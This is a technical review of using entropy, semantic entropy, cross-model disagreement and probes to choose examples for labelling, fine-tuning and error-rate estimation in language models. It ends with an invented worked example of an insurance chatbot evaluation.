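In *STAR*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated why entropy failed when they trained a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and 500 random labelled examples, then added 500 per round up to 5,000. For OpenBookQA, the smallest dataset, they added 200 per round up to 2,000. Their entropy score was the sum of the token entropies in the model's answer. The table gives the area under the learning curve, out of 100.

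| Selection | GSM8K (mathematics) | BoolQ (yes or no) | OpenBookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.37 | 60.46 | 63.44 |
| Entropy | 27.16 | 60.65 | 63.36 |
| Entropy, blended with the base model's | 27.68 | 61.01 | 64.51 |
| Full STAR method | 28.83 | 61.91 | 66.17 |

In Zhang and colleagues' table, selecting examples by entropy with LoRA looks about as good as choosing them at random, although they describe uncertainty selection as worse. Their other uncertainty score did fall clearly behind random choice on BoolQ, at 58.39. They call it "predictive entropy", but it is the model's loss on the correct answer, so a team would need the label to compute it.

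When Zhang and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, uncertainty selection beat random choice, so the scores contained some useful information. They propose two reasons why this advantage disappeared with LoRA.

Zhang and colleagues call one of them the uncertainty gap. LoRA's added weights have no effect at the start, so the earliest scores are the base model's. After one round of training, the entropies had almost no correlation with the base model's, whereas scores from later rounds agreed with one another much better. The examples that looked uncertain at the start may therefore not be the most useful for training the added weights. However, they measured this on the 1,000 examples with the highest initial entropy. Restricting the range of the base model's scores lowers their correlation with other scores, so the true gap is probably smaller.

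Their other explanation is overconfidence. On BoolQ, the LoRA model's confidence in its wrong answers was as high as 70%, more than the untrained model's confidence in its own wrong answers. This is weak evidence, because the LoRA model was right 73% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated model with 73% confidence in every answer would also have 73% confidence in its mistakes. The untrained model is also a poor baseline, since it was right only 45% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

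To close the uncertainty gap, Zhang and colleagues blend the two models' entropies:

$$\mu = \lambda(t)\,\mu_{\text{base}} + (1 - \lambda(t))\,\mu_{\text{tuned}}$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ falls with each round $t$. If a question has an entropy of 1.0 nat in the base model and 0.1 in the tuned one, its score is 0.82 when $\lambda$ is 0.8 and 0.28 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The score therefore depends mostly on the base model in early rounds, when the added weights have been trained on little data. The only extra computation is one pass of the base model over the pool.

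The full method also changes training by shrinking one part of the added weights to limit overfitting. It randomly switches off units in the other part during both training and scoring, so that entropy can be averaged over several passes. These changes could improve the model whichever examples it trained on, and the random baseline doesn't have them, so the row for blending alone is a fairer test of selection. Blending alone beats random choice by 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is encouraging but small, and the table gives no margin of error.

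### A broader test against random choice

Oh and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using newer models. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with online DPO, in which a judge compares replies written by the model being trained. The data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver, to three sizes of GPT-5.

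Muldrew and colleagues ranked prompts by sequence entropy, which tends to favour prompts that get long replies, and kept those with the highest entropy. From these, they chose the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward, which they call preference certainty.

They ran each setting three times and measured how often the judge preferred the model's replies after DPO to its replies before DPO. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether the training had damaged the model's general abilities. The table gives seven of their 27 comparisons, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

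| Task | Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3 1.7B, Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
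| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

Across all 27 comparisons, selection had the higher win rate in 10 and random choice in 17. Selection also took about 20 times as long, 181 seconds per cycle compared with 9. The extra time is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels, but it would matter little to a team that pays experts by the hour if the selected examples were actually better.

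Oh and colleagues see one possible benefit of selection, which is that it may preserve accuracy. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness with the Beaver or DeBERTa judge, choosing examples at random greatly reduced accuracy on average, while selection left it almost unchanged. The results of random choice varied enormously between runs, which suggests that one or two runs collapsed and the rest were fine. In one such collapse, Gemma's replies shrank from about 200 characters to nothing over 500 training steps while its win rate rose above 70%, so high win rates with these judges can be meaningless.

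Selecting examples by entropy probably doesn't reliably prevent collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 settings with random choice and in three with selection by entropy. One of those three is the Llama result in the table, where random choice caused no damage. With three runs per setting, the difference between six collapses and three could easily be chance.

Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to strong pretraining rather than to entropy. They think that preference training mainly adjusts a model's style, and that the replies the model generates during training are already varied and informative enough for a random sample to work well.

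In all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, the most capable ones, random choice had the higher win rate, by 3 to 19 points. If every prompt were about equally useful, selected prompts should do as well as random ones. The selected examples were probably worse in some way, perhaps because they were less varied or because the rule favoured long replies.

Even so, the experiment can't show that entropy was at fault. The rule had two stages, and Oh and colleagues didn't test them separately. The reward gap had worked well for Muldrew and colleagues, so whatever made it fail here may also have made entropy fail. In addition, all the runs used LoRA and models with at most seven billion parameters.

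### Where uncertainty selection helped

A better test of the signal keeps the pool and the training method fixed and changes only the score. *KA2L* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The paper's own method uses semantic entropy to label a sample of questions "known" or "unknown". It then trains a small classifier to predict this label from the model's internal activations, so the remaining questions can be sorted without sampling answers to each one.

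Every method chose 5,000 training questions from the same pool of 10,000. The table gives ROUGE-L scores (out of 100), which measure how closely the trained model's answers match the reference answers.

| Training questions | NQ-Open | MedMCQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random | 38.5 | 26.7 | 45.3 |
| 5,000 with the highest first-token entropy | 37.9 | 26.7 | 46.3 |
| 5,000 "known" | 32.6 | 23.4 | 43.1 |
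| 5,000 "unknown" | 45.0 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| All 10,000 | 45.2 | 30.1 | 49.8 |

Choosing examples by first-token entropy worked about as well as choosing them at random, while training on the "unknown" questions worked nearly as well as training on the whole pool. There was therefore room to improve on random choice, and first-token entropy failed because it was a poor signal, as one would expect when the answers are free text.

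The size of the gain is less certain, because Yin and colleagues built the pool from 5,000 questions that their classifier had called unknown and 5,000 that it had called known. Their method only had to recover a split it had already made, and a natural pool might contain far fewer redundant questions. Training on 10,000 unknown questions instead of 5,000 also raised the NQ-Open score from 45 to 59, which is odd because the model had to answer from memory, and learning one set of facts should help little with another. Some test questions may have overlapped with the training questions.

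Token probabilities can also work for choosing examples. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a small "student" model to choose questions, which a larger "teacher" model then used as examples for writing new questions and answers. The student trained on this new material. Each question's score was the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in the student's most probable answer, where $p$ is the probability the student assigned to each token. This score is closely related to token-averaged entropy.

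Kessler and colleagues tested this on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and an arithmetic game, with a different instruction-tuned student for each. Selecting examples by the score worked best overall, ahead of using reward models or a large language model as judge. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more training data to match the best rule on each task. The students' token probabilities were therefore still useful for selection, despite overconfidence from tuning.

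Selecting the 1,000 highest-scoring questions worked, but sampling questions with probability proportional to the exponential of their score gave almost the same mix as uniform sampling. Scores averaged over tokens are often close together, which would explain this. A question scoring 0.3 nats is only about 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.1, but it always ranks higher in a sorted list. Close scores therefore did not hurt selection by rank, as long as their order was informative.

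This success may not carry over to a team that pays people to label existing items. The teacher wrote a new question and a new solution each time, so a confusing or badly written question didn't have to become a bad training example. An individual question's score also correlated only weakly with the score of the new question based on it. Selection worked by making the batch of new material harder on average.

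### Uncertain items and useful items

A model can be uncertain about a question because it lacks knowledge that a label would supply, or because the question has no single answer. Yin and colleagues give the example of a question about who holds the record for most knockouts in boxing. The model's ten sampled answers included Muhammad Ali, George Foreman and Joe Louis, but not Archie Moore, the reference answer. Training on that answer could teach the model something. Kadavath and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a celebrated civil rights leader. A model that spreads its answers over ten suitable people also has high entropy, even after the answers are grouped by meaning, but labelling one of them as correct would teach it very little. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy can't fully separate these two cases.

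One way to tell them apart is to compare several versions of a model, each trained slightly differently on the same labels. If version $k$ of $K$ gives the answers probabilities $p_k$, then

$$H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + I$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The right side is the sum of the individual versions' average entropy and their disagreement $I$, which is the mutual information.

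Suppose two versions of a model answer a yes-or-no question. If the question is ambiguous, both versions may give each answer 50%. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the disagreement is zero. If the labels so far don't settle the answer, one version may put 99% on "yes" and the other 99% on "no". The averaged prediction again has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but 0.64 of it is disagreement, which a label could resolve. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, so a team with just one version would rank the ambiguous question far higher.

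STAR randomly switches off units to produce several versions of a model. Zhang and colleagues average the versions' entropies, which leaves out how much the versions disagree. Their method still improved the results, perhaps because averaging made the scores less noisy or because its other changes to training helped. Using the disagreement instead would be a natural next test.

Some high-scoring items are faulty, such as garbled text or a translation that does not match its source. A rule that favours high scores can select these items and train the model on their errors. Labellers are also most likely to make mistakes on difficult items. In active testing, by contrast, mislabelled items with low entropy cause trouble because the rule rarely draws them.

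Azeemi, Qazi and Raza (2026), in *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning*, filter the pool before selection. A very simple language model sets aside items with surprising text, which are more likely to be faulty. A larger model then evaluates whether some of these are suitable for training after all. The uncertainty rule selects from the remaining quarter of the pool.

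On English-to-German translation, this gave a quality score of 30.97 after five rounds, compared with 30.57 when the same uncertainty rule was applied to the whole pool. Azeemi and colleagues suggest that removing faulty examples caused the improvement. Filtering also helped slightly on film reviews, but it made uncertainty selection slightly worse on email summaries and news topics. Speed was the more dependable benefit, with the translation experiment taking 12 hours instead of 46. Their models had fewer than 140 million parameters, so the effect on a modern chatbot could be different.

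Knowing exactly which questions a model gets wrong doesn't guarantee useful training examples. Kessler and colleagues prioritized questions that the student had answered wrongly, which are the ones a score with an AUROC of 100% would rank first. This worked about as well as the best other methods on three of the four tasks, but much worse than random choice on school-level mathematics problems. Choosing examples by the student's loss on the correct answer also worked less well than choosing them by its loss on its own answer. A team whose entropy scores have a high AUROC therefore still needs to compare training on the selected examples with training on randomly chosen ones.

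A team can begin by reading the 50 highest-scoring examples and counting how many are ambiguous, faulty or merely long. If most are, the team can save its labelling budget until it has a better way to score examples. If most look like real gaps in the model's knowledge, a small trial is worthwhile, with several training runs for each method. If results have a standard deviation of two points between runs, three runs of each method leave a standard error of about 1.6 points on the difference, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The test questions should be a random sample, because a test set chosen by entropy would favour the model trained on similar questions.

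## Correcting or replacing the entropy score

A correction helps only with the fault it addresses. Grouping answers by meaning removes the effect of wording but not overconfidence, while raising the temperature reduces overconfidence but does nothing about wording. The options also differ in what they require:

| Option | Fault it addresses | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Probabilities too extreme | Probabilities of all the options | About 100 labels per type of question |
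| Base model's probabilities | Probabilities too extreme | Open weights | One pass per question |
| Asking for confidence | No usable token probabilities | Text | One short reply per question |
| Grouping by meaning | Wording | Text | About ten answers per question |
| Raw logits | Repeated wrong answers | Logits | About ten answers per question |
| A second model | Repeated wrong answers | Text or open weights | One pass or one answer per question |
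| A probe of internal states | Repeated wrong answers | Open weights | Several hundred labels |
| Strata or partly uniform sampling | Extreme weights | The existing scores | None |

### Raising the temperature

Dividing a model's logits by a temperature above 1 makes its probabilities less extreme. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

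When every question has two options, a single temperature can't change their order by entropy, because it divides every question's log-odds by the same number. It does change the ratios between entropies. A temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86, and 0.9999 into 0.976. The ratio of the first question's entropy to the second's falls from 55 to about 3.5. The correction is therefore useful for sampling questions in proportion to entropy, but it makes no difference when ranking them by entropy.

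With more options, a higher temperature can change the ranking, as sharpening can. Whether the new ranking is better depends on which questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

One temperature may not suit every task. Suppose a model has 97% confidence in its answers to yes-or-no questions about law and arithmetic, but is right on 84% of the law questions and 95% of the arithmetic ones. Correcting this overconfidence takes a temperature of about 2.1 for law and about 1.2 for arithmetic. Using a different temperature for each task can change the entropy ranking even when each question has only two options. For example, a law question answered with 97% confidence starts with less entropy than an arithmetic question answered with 96% confidence, but ranks as more uncertain after correction, when the probabilities are 84% and 94%.

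Published results mostly support fitting a separate temperature for each task. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset, and *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the best temperature on one dataset typically fails to improve calibration on others. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* fits a separate temperature for each combination of model and dataset. A team can fit its own by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a random sample of labelled questions.

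Temperature scaling is safest on option probabilities that the team has rescaled to add up to one. Over a whole vocabulary, it can give far too much weight to unlikely tokens. If a model puts 99% on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 others, a temperature of 2.5 reduces the top token's probability to 0.6%. Real distributions are less even, but a temperature fitted to option letters could still ruin a token-averaged score.

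For other scores, the team can fit a logistic curve that converts entropy into a probability of error without changing the order of the questions. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested such curves on multiple-choice questions. With entropy alone, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.073 for Qwen3 1.7B. Combining three confidence measures lowered it to 0.014 and 0.021, respectively.

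### Using the base model's probabilities

If the developer has published the base model, the team can compute entropy from it instead. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved when the prompt included a few solved examples and worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

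The base model's entropy doesn't measure the uncertainty of the model the team wants to evaluate or train. Tuning often raises accuracy, and the base model is then unsure about some questions that the tuned model answers correctly. The team can account for both models with the cross-entropy between them, using the base model as the surrogate. Suppose the base model gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 as the capital of Australia, while the tuned model gives Sydney 0.99. The tuned model's entropy is only 0.06 nats, but the cross-entropy is 2.77. If the tuned model gave Canberra 0.99 instead, the cross-entropy would still be 1.85, so ranking by cross-entropy also selects many questions that the tuned model gets right.

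A base model can also help calibrate its tuned version without labels, through a method by Luo and colleagues that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe. There is less evidence that base-model scores improve selection, though blending entropies produced a small gain in STAR.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A team that can see only a model's text output can ask the model for its confidence, but tuned models usually overstate it. Leng and colleagues asked models to score their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The scores covered a fairly wide range before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards. Scores this close together produce many ties, and temperature scaling can't break them.

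Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy based on the ownership bias they found. They put the model's answer in the user's message, as if the user had suggested it, and then ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. The table shows how much this lowered the ECE. The first four rows are averages over six open-weight models.

| Questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
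|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| MMLU without listed options | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The gains varied greatly between models. For percentages on MMLU, the ECE fell by 0.35 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. Much overconfidence probably remains, since the average ECE for percentages was 0.61 in the earlier experiment and a reduction of 0.18 would leave it at about 0.43.

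A lower ECE doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but there is some reason to expect one. For many wrong options, the models' confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. A team can measure AUROC both ways on its pilot labels, which requires one short reply per question.

Another way to improve the model's judgement is to show it several of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them is true. Kadavath and colleagues found that this helped considerably on short answers and less on long ones. They tested base models, so the benefit for a modern chatbot is less certain.

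### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy is zero when all sampled answers have the same meaning, even if they are all wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these consistent errors, where a model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all agreed. They tested nine tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes.

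Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of separating wrong answers from right ones. One was a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations for questions with known answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 75% | 56% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 79% | 66% |
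| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probe of the model | 91% | 81% |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 94% | 86% |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues had chosen errors on which the model's answers agreed. The results for the other scores are more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better than using token probabilities, and the probes worked much better than either.

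Sometimes a model has a plausible second answer that sampling misses. Ten samples have a 60% chance of missing an answer with a probability of 5%. Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for such answers by finding the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, replacing them with likely alternatives and having the model complete the rest. They then weight the new answers to correct for the bias this search introduces. This makes the estimate of semantic entropy more accurate, but it can't help when the model puts almost all its probability on one wrong answer.

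**Raw logits.** Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) argues that this level is higher on subjects the model knows well. Its score is the negative of the average logit of the tokens in the sampled answers. On questions where all the answers had the same meaning, the score's AUROC was between 59% and 67% for two models and two question sets, while semantic entropy's was necessarily 50%. Across all questions, the score's AUROC was three to six points higher than semantic entropy's.

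This is a modest improvement, and they compared the score only with semantic entropy. Ordinary token probabilities, which can also vary when all the answers agree, might have done as well. There is also no strong reason to expect the level of the logits to be meaningful, because the standard pretraining loss depends only on probabilities. The score requires the logits, which can't be recovered from the log-probabilities that some commercial interfaces return.

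**A second model.** Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses this by having a second model read the first model's answer. Its main score, cross-model perplexity, is the exponential of the average of $-\ln p$ over the answer's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the second model gives each token. Computing the score takes one pass through the second model, which doesn't need to generate any text.

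On MMLU, the average AUROC was 73% for cross-model perplexity and 60% for the first model's own token-averaged entropy. The second model didn't have to be stronger, as long as it came from a different family. On mathematical word problems the gain was only four points, and on trivia questions without a reference passage the first model's own entropy did slightly better. For Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions with a passage, cross-model perplexity from Qwen 7B had an AUROC of 42%, compared with 85% for Mistral's own entropy. A correct answer can also get a poor score because the second model would have worded it differently.

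For one-letter answers, cross-model perplexity is one divided by the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer. Kossen and colleagues derived a score for estimating error rates that is one minus the same probability, so the two scores rank questions in the same order.

Gorbett and Jana also had the second model answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

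| Score | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 75% | 68% | 76% | 62% |
| Whether the two answers match | 76% | 78% | 79% | 90% |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 61% | 75% | 80% | 73% |

Matching answers did best or nearly best on every task. The 90% in mathematics is partly due to second models that were much better at the problems, and a team with access to such a model might use its answers directly. A match is either yes or no, so it can't rank individual questions, but it can divide a pool into strata.

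A fairer test of disagreement uses models of similar strength and the same number of answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. All the models were tuned and had seven to nine billion parameters. The score is one minus the average similarity between the first model's answers and the answers from all the models. Using five models improved the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 15 points on HotpotQA. Disagreement between models was most informative where the first model's own answers agreed.

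The benefit was smaller in practice. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the rest were right with five models and 66.2% with one. On mathematical word problems, five models did slightly worse than one by this measure. Disagreement also means little for tasks with many good answers, such as summarising an article. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may share mistakes.

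Comparing a model with a second copy of itself is less useful than comparing it with a different model. *One Model, Two Precisions* compared copies of Qwen3 0.6B with weights stored at different numerical precisions. Disagreement between them had an AUROC of 68.4%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary entropy. Asking the question again with the options in a different order was a better use of the extra computation.

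As part of their LProp system, Shi and colleagues trained a probe on a language model's internal states to predict whether an answer was wrong. On HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC was 81% with Qwen3 8B and 90% with Qwen2.5 7B, about ten points better than token-averaged entropy and five to seven points better than semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, it was 72%, six points better than token-averaged entropy. They didn't report separate results for repeated wrong answers.

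The probes needed 512 labelled questions for training and another 128 for development, far too many for a team that can afford only 100 labels. Older labelled questions could supply the training data if they are similar enough to the new ones. When Tan and colleagues trained their probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the average AUROC on repeated errors fell from 81% to 75% with one model and from 86% to 83% with a second. The probes still did much better than semantic entropy.

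### Changing how the team uses the scores

When the order of the scores is good but their values are too extreme, the team can keep the scores and change the sampling. One way is to mix in uniform sampling:

$$q(i) = (1 - \epsilon)\,\frac{a(x_i)}{\sum_j a(x_j)} + \frac{\epsilon}{N}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, every question is at least half as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling, so no answer gets a weight much above 2. In a large pool, this keeps the relative MSE at about 200% or less, however bad the scores are.

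The next table uses the invented pool from earlier, in which the target model had a 1% chance of error on 90% of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. The surrogate gives one answer a probability of 0.9999 on each easy question and splits its probability evenly between answers on the hard ones. The last column shows what happens if the surrogate's scores are unrelated to the target's errors and every question has the same 5.9% chance of error.

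| Method | Relative MSE, informative scores | Relative MSE, useless scores |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to entropy | 1,100% | 6,600% |
| The same, with a minimum of a tenth of the uniform probability | 170% | 950% |
| In proportion to entropy at a temperature of 2.5 | 41% | 140% |
| Half in proportion to entropy, half uniform | 42% | 180% |
| Two strata, with labels in proportion to size | 61% | 100% |

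The temperature correction and the half-uniform method remove almost all the damage from overconfidence, but they still do worse than random selection if the scores are useless. Stratified sampling with labels allocated in proportion to stratum size gains less but carries practically no risk, so it is the better choice for a team that has only a rough idea of its AUROC.

For training, the team may also want more variety, because the 100 highest-entropy questions could include 20 versions of the same one. Labelling all 20 would teach the model little more than labelling two. The team can group the pool by topic and take the highest-scoring questions from each group. For evaluation, the team still needs to know each question's probability of being selected, so it should use the topics as strata and draw at random within each.

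### A worked decision

An insurance company has logs of 20,000 customer questions and its chatbot's one- or two-sentence answers. It wants to estimate the share of wrong answers with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An expert charges $20 to check each answer. The company has a smaller open-weight model it can use as a surrogate. All the numbers here are invented.

**Pilot labels.** The expert checks 100 random answers and finds 22 wrong. At that error rate, choosing answers at random would take about 735 labels in total. The company could stop now if it needed only a rough figure, with a standard error of four or five points. For the more precise estimate, even a saving of 10% would be worth about $1,500, so it's worth continuing.

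The surrogate's token-averaged entropy has an AUROC of 56% on the pilot answers, with a standard error of about seven points, so it may be no better than chance. With a result this close to 50%, the company should look for a cause before trying another score. An AUROC of 75% would have been a good reason to keep the score and go straight to the simulation.

**Sequence and semantic entropy.** The company samples ten surrogate answers to each of 50 questions. Sequence entropy exceeds semantic entropy by 2.1 nats on average. This gap varies more across questions (standard deviation 1.3) than semantic entropy does (0.5), so wording has a large effect on the ranking. This suggests grouping answers by meaning. If the gap had been nearly the same for every question, wording would not have explained the poor ranking, and the next step would have been to try a second model or a probe.

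On the 100 pilot questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 68%, which is probably better than chance.

**Scores near zero.** Semantic entropy is exactly zero for 64 of the pilot questions, and these include nine of the chatbot's 22 errors. Sampling in proportion to entropy would produce extreme weights, so strata or partly uniform sampling would be better. The company also needs a way to find mistakes the chatbot repeats, though the sampling change would have been enough if the zero group had contained only one or two errors.

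The surrogate is already a second model. The company checks whether its unanimous answers match the chatbot's logged ones, which requires no new answers. This divides the pilot questions into four strata:

| Stratum | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero entropy, surrogate agrees with chatbot | 44 | 3 |
| Zero entropy, surrogate disagrees | 20 | 6 |
| Lower half of the other scores | 18 | 4 |
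| Upper half of the other scores | 18 | 9 |

If labels were allocated to these strata in proportion to their size, the relative MSE would be about 85%. That is probably optimistic, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

**Simulation.** The company has 2,000 questions from an earlier evaluation with reference answers, so a program can grade the chatbot on all of them. It pretends not to know the results, draws 300 questions by each method, estimates the error rate and compares it with the true one. It repeats this 100,000 times:

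| Method | Relative MSE |
|---|---|
| In proportion to semantic entropy, with a minimum of a tenth of the uniform probability | 500% |
| Half in proportion to semantic entropy, half uniform | 115% |
| Strata by semantic entropy | 91% |
| Strata by semantic entropy and agreement | 88% |

The four strata are the best choice. They reduce the number of labels from about 735 to 650, which saves $1,700 at $20 a label. To use them, the company has to generate 200,000 short answers with the surrogate and set up the grouping. This extra work may be worthwhile at that price, but it would not be at $1 a label.

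If the company wanted labels for training instead, it would hide the labels of the older questions, train several copies of the model on selected questions and several on random ones, and compare the two groups of models on a randomly chosen test set.

In either case, the company should abandon selection if the best method does no better than random choice in the simulation, or if scoring costs more than the labels it saves. It can still use the 100 pilot labels, since they are a random sample, and have the expert check another 635 answers chosen at random.
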